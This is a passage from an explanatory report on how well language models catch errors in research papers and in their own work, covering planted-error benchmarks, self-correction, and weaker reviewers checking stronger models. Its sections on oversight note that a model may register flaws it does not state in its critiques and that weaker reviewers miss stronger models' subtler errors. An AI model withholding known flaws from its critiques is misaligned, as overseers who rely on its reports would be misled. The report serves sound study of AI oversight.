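The request probably mattered too. A referee report also covers novelty, clarity and importance, and a referee who notices an exaggerated claim may not mention it because something else seems more pressing. A referee told to find errors doesn't have to weigh them against these other topics. In 2023, Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 short papers. According to *FLAWS*, models did poorly when asked to review the papers but better when asked to find errors.

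Dycke and Gurevych found no clear link between a model's size and its sensitivity. However, all twelve reviewers had sensitivities between 0.018 and 0.126, so their order may be little more than chance. The study is the most direct attempt to test reasoning across a paper, but it can't show that whole-document flaws are harder to find than local ones. It has no local errors for comparison, since a changed spelling isn't a mistake that a reviewer ought to report.

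### Typos, mismatches and contradictions

Zubeldia and colleagues also asked for an ordinary referee report in part of their study, but they checked whether the report identified the planted error. GPT-5.5's 60.5% catch rate in astrophysics came from these reports. So a recent model can find errors of this kind even when it is only asked for a review.

The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints of at most 20 pages, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and what the researchers call general issues, which range from typos to contradictions between sections. They made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy contained one error of each type, and each type appeared once at each severity level across the three copies. The average catch rate rose with severity, but the rate for general issues, the most relevant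 type for comparing local and whole-document flaws, was lowest at the middle level.

| Level | Typical general issues | Caught in astrophysics | Caught in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | A typo, a broken section number, a symbol that changes locally | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| Clear | A method that doesn't match the results, a pointer to the wrong figure, a mention of evidence that isn't in the paper | 41.0% | 45.2% |
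| Blatant | An abstract that contradicts the body, a conclusion far wider than the study, a method that contradicts the experiment | 69.3% | 80.7% |

These figures average over the reviewers that caught more than a handful of errors. In both fields, reviewers caught subtle errors more often than clear ones. Nearly all the subtle errors are local and harmless, while most of the clear ones require comparing parts of the paper. This result is the closest to a direct answer to the section's question, but reviewers caught blatant errors most often, and most of those also require comparing distant passages.

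The examples suggest why. In one altered paper, the abstract says that the computation required grows steeply with the number of signal components, while the body says it grows only mildly and presents this as a strength. Both passages concern the paper's main selling point, so a reader who remembers one will probably notice that the other contradicts it. In another paper, the altered sentence says that shorter baselines performed badly in "our preliminary checks", which the paper never describes. The sentence reads naturally, so to catch the problem the reviewer has to wonder whether the checks exist and then search the paper for a description of them.

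Fifteen errors per level in each field is a small sample, and the levels don't cleanly separate local errors from whole-document ones. One of the clear errors is labeling a quantity the duration of the contracting phase when the same section defines it as the duration of the expanding phase, so a reviewer can catch it within that section.

Numerical errors, by contrast, mostly narrow in scope as they become more severe. Many of the subtle ones are inconsistencies between distant passages, such as an abstract that gives the upper end of a range as 0.35 when the body gives 0.34. Two of the three kinds of blatant numerical error are visible in one place. For example, one altered sentence describes about 40% of a set of models as inadmissible and the remaining 75% as acceptable. Catch rates rose with severity, from 53.6% for subtle errors to 58.7% and then 72.0% in astrophysics, and from 57.0%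 to 69.6% and then 71.1% in machine learning.

Reviewers did best on the most glaring errors, both among the general issues, which were mostly spread across the paper, and among the errors in numbers, which were mostly confined to a sentence. This is the main reason to think visibility matters at least as much as scope. The researchers have released their list of errors, so somebody could test this more directly by sorting the errors by the distance between the conflicting passages.

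### Does a better reviewer gain more on the wider flaws?

If weak reviewers struggle mainly with searching across a document, a better reviewer should have its largest advantage on errors that require such a search. Zubeldia and colleagues tested three general models with a one-sentence request; GPT-5.5 performed best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. The table shows GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini in percentage points, first with that request and then with instructions of nearly 6,000 words.

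| Type of error | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71 | 30 | 67 | 29 |
| Numbers | 67 | 22 | 76 | 33 |
| General issues | 40 | 37 | 40 | 27 |
| Citations | 18 | 7 | 29 | 31 |

With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5's lead was largest on mathematics and numbers, many of which a reviewer can check within a passage. The search explanation predicts the opposite. But much of the lead may reflect which checks the models attempted rather than which they could do. When they reviewed untouched papers with the same request, they raised almost no objections to mathematics or numbers. With the long instructions, which included those checks, Gemini's catch rate for mathematical errors in astrophysics rose from 2.4% to 45.2%.

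Once both models had the long instructions, GPT-5.5's largest lead in astrophysics was on general issues, which fits the search explanation. In machine learning, its leads on the four types were about equal. Most of the catch rates have a margin of error of around ten points, so both patterns are uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a frontier model, so a much weaker reviewer could produce different results.

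A shorter prompt, of 471 words, separates the effect of naming the errors from the effect of explaining how to look for them. It lists the four types, including inconsistencies between sections, with a brief example of each. With this prompt, Gemini caught 40.5% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, but its catch rate for general issues fell from 26.7% to 11.1%. The same happened to a lesser degree with Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-5.5 improved slightly on general issues.

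The long instructions require a separate pass to check that sections agree, and a check that every figure, table or result mentioned in the text appears in the paper. Compared with the short list, they raised the average catch rate for general issues by 14 points in astrophysics and 13 in machine learning. A reviewer given only a list that includes inconsistencies may still focus on calculations. For flaws that span a document, a procedure for comparing the parts seems to help more than a reminder that such flaws exist.

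The short list also led to more false alarms in astrophysics. Between 17% and 27% of the problems the three models reported in untouched papers were clearly wrong, compared with 3% to 6% under the long instructions. These percentages, like the false-positive rates under 10% that most reviewers achieved in this study, are shares of all the problems reported. A strict false-alarm rate would instead be the share of sound papers that receive a wrong flag.

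Reports of general issues were much more reliable than reports of mathematical errors. Judges rejected 3% of the more capable reviewers' general-issue reports, but 30% of their mathematical ones in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The judges were also models, and they agreed far less about these reports than about whether a review had caught a planted error.

### Dividing the paper among specialists

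One way to cope with a long document is to split the work. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has separate modules for citations, mathematics and numbers, plus a group of models that read the whole paper for general issues. The citation module downloads the cited papers, and the mathematics and number modules use software to check claims. Skepthical caught 70.6% of all the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. It caught 82.2% of the general issues in astrophysics, while Claude Code, a coding agent with the same instructions, caught 55.6%.

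In Skepthical's astrophysics reviews, the number module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the full review caught, and the citation module identified 11 of the 21 citation errors. But the mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. Models that read the whole paper caught most of the rest. The citation and number modules missed errors mainly because they never selected the faulty statements for checking, so a specialist tool can be very reliable at confirming errors and still miss some.

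It is hard to say how much the division of labour helped. Skepthical combines models from three companies, and different reviewers tend to catch different errors, so this variety alone could explain part of its lead. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt also came within two points of Skepthical's total in both fields, though with far more false reports.

The 14-billion-parameter detector from PaperAudit-Bench, another benchmark of errors in research papers, reads each paper in chunks, so it could easily miss contradictions between sections. It caught only 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. But it also missed nearly all the errors in numbers and mathematics, so reading in chunks can't fully explain its low detection rate.

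### What it would take to isolate scope

Son and colleagues tested the effect of length fairly directly by keeping the error the same and removing the rest of the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues did the same for the prompt by keeping the papers the same and changing the instructions. None of the four studies varied scope while holding everything else fixed. *One Thousand and One Pairs* comes closer because it sorts claims about novels by scope, but its reviewers are given the claim to check, whereas a reviewer of a research plan has to work out what to check.

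The missing experiment would be fairly easy to build. It could use a 30-page version of the tutoring plan in which page 3 says that schools decide for themselves whether to join. In one copy, the next sentence would say that a lottery decides which schools take part. In another, that sentence would appear on page 25. The contradiction, the length and the request to the reviewer would stay the same, and only the distance between the two statements would change. A third copy, with no contradiction, would measure false alarms.

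Another set of copies could leave out the lottery and describe only the volunteers and the comparison, so that the reviewer has to infer the conflict. Testing strong and weak reviewers on every set, across many plans, would show whether distance alone lowers the catch rate and whether it does so more for weak reviewers. It would also separate the effect of distance from the effect of having to infer a problem that no sentence in the plan states.

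## Can a model find the fatal flaws in its own work?

Models can sometimes find fatal flaws in their own work, but the tests so far give little reason to rely on this. Models catch some of their own calculation errors. They do worse when a mistake comes from a false belief, and they often reject correct answers. Most of these tests use puzzles or exam questions rather than research plans, and many of the models tested are several generations old.

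Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer first. One possible reason is that a reviewer sees the finished work. A model drafting the tutoring plan may write the recruitment rule before choosing the comparison, but a model rereading the plan can see both.

### Larger models and their own summaries

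In an early test at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. A typical critique is that a story supposedly set in a medieval kingdom actually takes place inside a video game. The same model wrote and criticised the summaries, so the reviewer had all the training the author had.

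People more often found the larger models' critiques of their own summaries helpful. But those summaries were also harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the worst models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models'. The critiques improved faster than the summaries became harder to fault, so larger models were better at critiquing their own work. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a general law.

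They also tested whether the critiques helped people. Paid labellers listed as many flaws as they could find in each summary, and some saw eight critiques from the model. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws. Labellers reported at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries with help and 54% without. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labellers with help also found more major and critical ones.

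Labellers with help might have accepted bad critiques. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each give or take about five points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged a similar share of critiques valid in both groups, 71% with help and 73% without.

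The increase from 27% to 45% is the best evidence that the critiques exposed serious flaws, but people wrote those summaries, so it isn't evidence that the model can find flaws in its own work. Nobody had an independent list of the flaws in the model's own summaries, so the results can't show how many it missed. The task was also easy for people, who needed about ten minutes at most. OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code, which is harder to check.

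### Registering a flaw without stating it

A model may give a bad answer a low rating and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and critiquing them. For discrimination, they asked the model whether an answer contained a flaw and recorded the probability it assigned to each reply:

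flaw score = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

They then measured how much each ability could improve the model's output:

- *G* is the average quality of a single answer.
- *D* is the average quality when the model writes two answers and the researchers keep the one with the lower flaw score.
- *C* is the average quality when they keep the one that comes off better in the model's critiques, after people have judged whether each critique is valid and how severe the problem is.

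*D* − *G* measures how well the model can distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, and *C* − *G* measures how well a person can do so using the model's critiques. *D* − *C* measures how much the flaw score detects that the critiques omit. Suppose 40% of single answers are perfect (*G*), compared with 50% of those selected by flaw score (*D*) and 46% of those selected by critique (*C*). Then *D* − *G* is 10 percentage points, *C* − *G* is 6 and *D* − *C* is 4.

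For the summaries, *D* − *C* was positive and didn't shrink in larger models. OpenAI's short account of the research, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concludes that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". A human overseer who reads only the critique won't learn about those problems.

"Know" may be too strong a word, however. A flaw score is a single number, and anything that tends to accompany bad answers can raise it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws. It would then give the summary a high flaw score without finding one. Similarly, a model might score the tutoring plan badly because the plan resembles weak evaluations in its training data, and then write a critique of the budget.

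On addition and reading comprehension, by contrast, critiques were more useful than flaw scores. The method slightly favors critiques, because someone checks each one and a wrong guess does no harm. Critiques also have this advantage in practice, as long as the person checking can tell which ones are valid.

### Slips and false beliefs

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether self-critique depends on the kind of mistake. Its benchmark, CriticBench, uses school mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that invite popular misconceptions. Five sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model answered the questions and then judged whether answers were correct.

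On the mathematics problems, larger models judged their own answers more accurately. In one example, the largest model calculated the price of a razor as if the customer had paid for two packs, but on review it identified the second pack as free. On the misconception questions, models of every size did about as well as guessing when judging their own answers. Luo and colleagues suggest that the false belief behind a wrong answer also distorts the model's review of it, whereas a second look can expose an arithmetic error.

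This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A direct test would give the model the missing fact and check whether its critique improved. The task was also harder because, where possible, the experiment used the wrong answer that a model gave most often, which is probably the one it is most likely to accept as correct.

Models also judged answers less accurately when their own repeated attempts at the question disagreed. Self-review is therefore less reliable on the questions models are most likely to get wrong.

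### When a second look makes things worse

A reviewer that finds flaws is only useful if it doesn't also reject sound work. Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, with no outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped when right |
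|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

Without the answer key, every score fell. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. With the key, the model revises only its wrong answers, so it can't lose a right one, and even random guessing would raise its score on multiple-choice questions. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on such keys.

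The wording of the request affected the result. After a single review, GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 88.0% with a request to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% with a request to verify the answer and explain. On 200 questions, the first drop is seven correct answers and the second is one. A request to look for problems can therefore raise a self-reviewer's false-alarm rate, as the strict prompt did for the models that Ho and colleagues tested on research proposals.

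Huang and colleagues also compared self-review with other uses of the same amount of computation. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses, they got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2% right.

### What an external checker contributes

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, separated the reviewer's verdict from its critique. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

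- In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched.
- In Blocksworld, it had to plan a series of moves that would rearrange a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but disguises the names, so that an action might be called "succumb".

In one set-up, GPT-4 reviewed its own solutions and tried again if it rejected them. In others, a conventional program that could test every solution with certainty did the checking. It reported either only that an answer was wrong or also the first error. In the last set-up, GPT-4 was given the original problem again each time, with no critique or record of its failures, until the program accepted a solution or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

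| Problem | One attempt | Self-review | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | No critique, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the critique. It came from the program, which detected a correct solution whenever GPT-4 happened to produce one. When the researchers dropped the program and took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 did about as well as with a single attempt.

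Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, while repeated attempts without critique reached only 68%. So an accurate critique can help a lot when the author is able to use it.

Self-review failed on two of the tasks because GPT-4 rejected nearly every proposed solution, whether or not it was correct. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so its balanced accuracy was 49% and 51%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. On the Game of 24 and Blocksworld, its balanced accuracy was 84% and 83%, but self-review improved the results only in Blocksworld.

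A Blocksworld plan can fail even though each move looks ordinary, because every move depends on where the earlier ones left the blocks. The checking program catches such failures by following the plan from start to finish and testing whether it reaches the goal. No comparable program exists for the tutoring plan. To write one, someone would have to define precisely what counts as learning whether tutoring works and then specify how volunteering affects the comparison, by which point they would already have found the flaw.

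### What reasoning models have changed

The GPT-4 version in the planning study dates from 2023. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and often recheck earlier steps. Because these models already do some self-review before anyone sees the answer, the losses that Huang and colleagues measured are a poor guide to how current models revise their work. Ebadian and colleagues found that extra reasoning also helped models pick out tampered research plans.

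Early reasoning models still missed many errors in long chains of reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 such chains in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning for a benchmark called DeltaBench. They divided each chain into sections, about 16 on average, and graduates in the relevant fields marked the sections that contained errors. In about two-thirds of the chains in which a model re-checked its work, none of the re-checks was effective. However, the researchers had selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so the collection may underrepresent cases in which re-checking fixed the problem.

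Reviewers had to identify every faulty section. DeltaBench scores them with F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × catch rate × share of flags that are right ÷ (catch rate + share of flags that are right)

GPT-4 Turbo, which isn't a reasoning model, scored highest at 41%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored 28% and 27%. Training to reason at length evidently didn't make those two models better reviewers, though this may not hold for their successors.

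He and colleagues also compared how three reasoning models did on their own chains and on those of other reasoning models.

| Reviewer | F1 on other models' reasoning | F1 on its own reasoning | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 21% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 20% | 16% | 20% |

DeepSeek-R1's errors may have been harder to find, since a larger share of its reasoning was useful and its remaining mistakes could have been subtler. But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain all three results, because the model with the easiest errors should then have scored higher on its own reasoning than on the others', and none did. The other two models' drops of four and five points are small enough to be due to chance, so only DeepSeek-R1's result is fairly strong evidence that a model is at a disadvantage when reviewing its own reasoning.

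DeltaBench also allows a rough comparison of local errors with errors in the overall approach. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors, and GPT-4o scored 33% and 26%. A bad strategy can make a whole solution fail even if every calculation is right, so these results fit the idea that fatal flaws are harder to find. The scores come from reviews of several models' reasoning, not from self-review.

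### Recognising a fact without recalling it

A model reviewing its own work may recognise a relevant fact that it failed to recall while writing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied this difference, which researchers call the generation–verification gap. For example, a model might fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but correctly confirm that the capital is Paris.

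To control what the models learned, Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on them. The models could usually recognise a fact before they could recall it, and they also recognised it more reliably than they recalled it after further training on unrelated material. After the researchers changed a fact in the training text, the models answered an open question with the new version but confirmed both the new answer and the old one.

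This could matter for self-review. Suppose the council's budget relied on a grant that the government had since abolished. A model that had learned about both the grant and its abolition might confirm that the grant exists, even if it would have mentioned the abolition when asked an open question about school funding.

More recent models show a similar gap. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When the researchers supplied a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve recall or overall verification in GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3 models. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, though it can reveal contradictions between facts the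 model has.

These experiments mostly involve single facts that somebody else proposes, whereas a self-reviewing model has to decide for itself which facts to check.

### Why a model misses its own flaw

None of these experiments had a recent model write a research plan and then search it for a fatal flaw. The nearest equivalent is the filtering step in *FLAWS*, where two models missed about half of the less obvious errors they had planted themselves. But the models planted those errors deliberately, whereas whoever wrote the tutoring plan believes it is sound.

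A model could miss the flaw in its own tutoring plan for any of three reasons:

- **Missing knowledge.** The model doesn't know that volunteers tend to differ from other people.
- **Shared assumptions.** The model knows this, but it treated the schools as interchangeable when it wrote the plan and does so again when it reviews it.
- **Self-preference.** The model judges its own text more favourably than it would judge the same text from another author.

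A researcher could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If explaining selection bias in general terms helps the model find the flaw, it probably lacked the knowledge or hadn't thought to apply it. Asking the model beforehand whether volunteers differ from other people would show which. If an equally knowledgeable model finds the flaw without help, the author's assumptions are the more likely cause. To test for self-preference, the researcher could show the model the same plan in two separate sessions, labelled once as its own and once as another model's. The model might recognise its own style regardless of the label, so the test would also need reworded versions of the plan.

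The results on misconceptions from Luo and colleagues point towards missing or false knowledge. There is also evidence that different models can share assumptions or gaps in knowledge. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, where both were right more than 90% of the time. Their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance. If two models each erred on 10% of questions, independent errors would coincide on 1% of questions, but at the rate in this experiment the figure would be more than 2%. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore removes some of the author's blind spots, but fewer than the two models' separate error rates suggest.

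The evidence for self-preference is weaker. It could explain DeepSeek-R1's low score on its own reasoning, but so could shared assumptions, and He and colleagues didn't vary the label. Models are not always lenient towards their own work. GPT-3.5 abandoned many right answers when Huang and colleagues asked it to review them, and GPT-4's self-review in graph colouring cut the number of solved problems from 16 to two. But those requests prompted the models to doubt their answers, so a model that has to decide whether its own plan is ready may be more lenient.

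Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding the author's identity could reduce self-preference, but it wouldn't help a model that doesn't know about selection bias. Giving that model a textbook on evaluation might fill the gap. A model that already knows the material may still need someone else to ask why the schools volunteered.

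## What happens when the reviewer is weaker than the author?

A stronger author makes fewer errors, but a given reviewer catches a smaller share of them. As the author improves, the work that passes review can therefore improve much less, or even get worse if the reviewer falls far enough behind. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and exam questions, where researchers know which answers are right.

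### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks, with every model serving as both author and reviewer. The benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions on college-level knowledge and 901 reasoning questions. Reviewers saw the problem and the author's full solution, but no answer key. They reasoned in writing, then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

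In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger Alibaba model. In all three subjects, nearly every reviewer tended to catch a smaller share of wrong solutions when the author was stronger. The author's strength had much less effect on how often reviewers accepted correct solutions, which was more than 70% of the time for most reviewers.

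A strong author's remaining errors may fall on the hardest problems, so Zhou and colleagues measured catch rates only on problems that every author had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per author. The errors themselves also differed. When GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, slips in arithmetic or basic facts, and missing final answers, it found them less often in the solutions of stronger authors.

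One problem in the study shows why this makes a reviewer's job harder. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd numbers, so the probability is (1 + 25) ÷ 36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added the probabilities of all of them, including those with odd sums, and got 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and calculated the right answer.

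GPT-4o answered 25/36 because it left out the case where both people pick 2. Everything after that omission was consistent with it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd, although its other review shows that it could solve the problem.

The tutoring plan could change in the same way. A weak author might write on one page that schools volunteer and on another that a lottery selects them. A stronger author would get the budget right and describe the volunteers consistently, but still compare them with the schools that declined. The second plan has fewer errors, but it lacks the contradiction that would alert a reviewer.

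These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best ones, so the 68% and 17% figures are a poor guide to current catch rates. The direction of the effect is more likely to last. It held when Zhou and colleagues used reasoning models as reviewers, when they used a model with 235 billion parameters, and when they changed the instructions.

### How much of the approved work is sound

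The two effects of a stronger author can be combined in one formula. Let *q* be the share of the author's work that is sound, *a* the share of sound work that the reviewer accepts, and *c* the catch rate. Then:

share of accepted work that is sound = *q* × *a* ÷ [*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *c*)]

The table applies this to 100 pieces of work, with invented numbers. The reviewer always accepts 90% of sound work.

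| Author and reviewer | Sound pieces accepted | Flawed pieces accepted | Share of accepted work that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author right 60% of the time, catch rate 70% | 54 | 12 | 81.8% |
| Author right 80% of the time, catch rate 30% | 72 | 14 | 83.7% |
| Author right 80% of the time, catch rate 20% | 72 | 16 | 81.8% |

Between the first two rows, the share of sound work rises by 20 percentage points before review but by less than two among approved work. The stronger author produces half as many flawed pieces, but more of them pass review. At a catch rate of 20%, the stronger author's approved work is no more reliable than the weaker author's, and at lower rates it is less reliable. At 10%, the reviewer accepts flawed and sound work equally often, so approved work is no more reliable than unreviewed work.

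*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the author's original accuracy from this share and calls the result the "verifier gain". It is 21.8 points in the first row and 3.7 in the second. The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the author kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. In the paper's tests with 12 models, it predicted the actual improvement better when authors had ten attempts than when they had three.

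Zhou and colleagues saw a similar gap narrow between two of Google's Gemma models when GPT-4o reviewed both. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter model led the 9-billion one by 10.3 points before review. Among the solutions GPT-4o accepted, the lead was only 2.5 points. Review helped authors of low to middling ability the most, because GPT-4o caught many of their errors while still accepting most of their correct solutions.

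### When a more capable reviewer helps

If stronger authors make subtler errors, the obvious remedy is a stronger reviewer. Across all problems, models that solved more of them also reviewed solutions more accurately, but Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship depends on problem difficulty, which they measured by the 15 models' average solve rate. They describe little relationship on easy problems, a steady one on medium problems and a threshold on hard ones.

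On the medium problems, where the models succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the reviewer's own ability to solve them.

On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. In one group of these problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. The researchers think that a reviewer has to solve such problems fairly reliably before it can check them well, and that none of their models was good enough. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment shows only the plateau, not the improvement that should follow.

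The choice of reviewer still matters on easy problems, despite the "little relationship" found there. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points, a gap that their ability to solve the problems can't explain. As with the two primes, a model may be able to solve a problem and still miss a subtle error in someone else's solution.

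Reviewers also reject correct work on hard problems, because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer can be wrong. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected a small model's correct answer of 1/3. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of its own.

This method can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the reviewer always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. It also accepts half of the wrong answers, if authors choose evenly between the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some reviewers did fall below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions.

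Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as a reviewer. GPT-4o was little or no better on the easiest problems, the hardest problems and the work of strong authors, mostly because both reviewers did badly there. Neither raised the author's accuracy by more than about 10 points. When the strongest author answered the reasoning questions, both caught fewer than half of its errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had slightly higher balanced accuracy only because it accepted more of the correct answers.

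### Reviewing proofs by frontier models

Most of these problems have a short final answer that a reviewer can compare with its own, but to review a proof, it has to check the argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and had three frontier models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write solutions. More than three-quarters of the solutions were for open-ended problems.

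Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Twenty-nine models, including the three that wrote the solutions, then judged every step. The table shows some of the results.

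| Reviewer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weaker reviewers failed by accepting too many wrong steps. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. By the formula, keeping only the steps it accepted would raise the share of correct steps from 58% to just 60%, while keeping only those GPT-5 accepted would raise it to 86%. When asked for the first wrong step in a solution, Llama-3.3-70B found it in only 1.3% of the flawed solutions.

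Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5 here but 58.0 on ProcessBench, an older test of the same task. The score combines the rate of accepting sound solutions with the rate of finding the first error in flawed ones. ProcessBench has easier problems as well as weaker authors, so the authors may not be the only reason for the higher score.

One of the missed errors resembles the flaw in the tutoring plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution states that an equation holds in general but shows it for only one value. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. A reviewer has to compare what the solution has shown with what it states to notice the gap.

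The results also partly support the finding that stronger authors' errors are harder to catch. For all three reviewers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the easiest errors to catch were those of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, which wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. An author's overall ability is therefore an imperfect guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

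When the three author models reviewed their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a reviewer may not need to be as capable as a frontier author.

That comparison relies on plain accuracy, which makes lenient reviewers look better than they are. A reviewer beats the author's score if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Suppose an author gets 50 of 100 steps right, and the reviewer rejects 10 of the wrong steps and one of the correct ones. The reviewer has judged 59 steps correctly but accepted 40 wrong ones.

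### When author and reviewer share mistakes

Shared mistakes make a reviewer less useful than its own error rate suggests, and the loss depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If the author is wrong at a rate *e*₁ and the reviewer at a rate *e*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* × √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

Suppose the author and the reviewer each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both are wrong on 1% of questions, so the reviewer catches 90% of the author's errors. If the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.56, both are wrong on 6%, and the reviewer catches 40%.

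Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had recent models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from a test called RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

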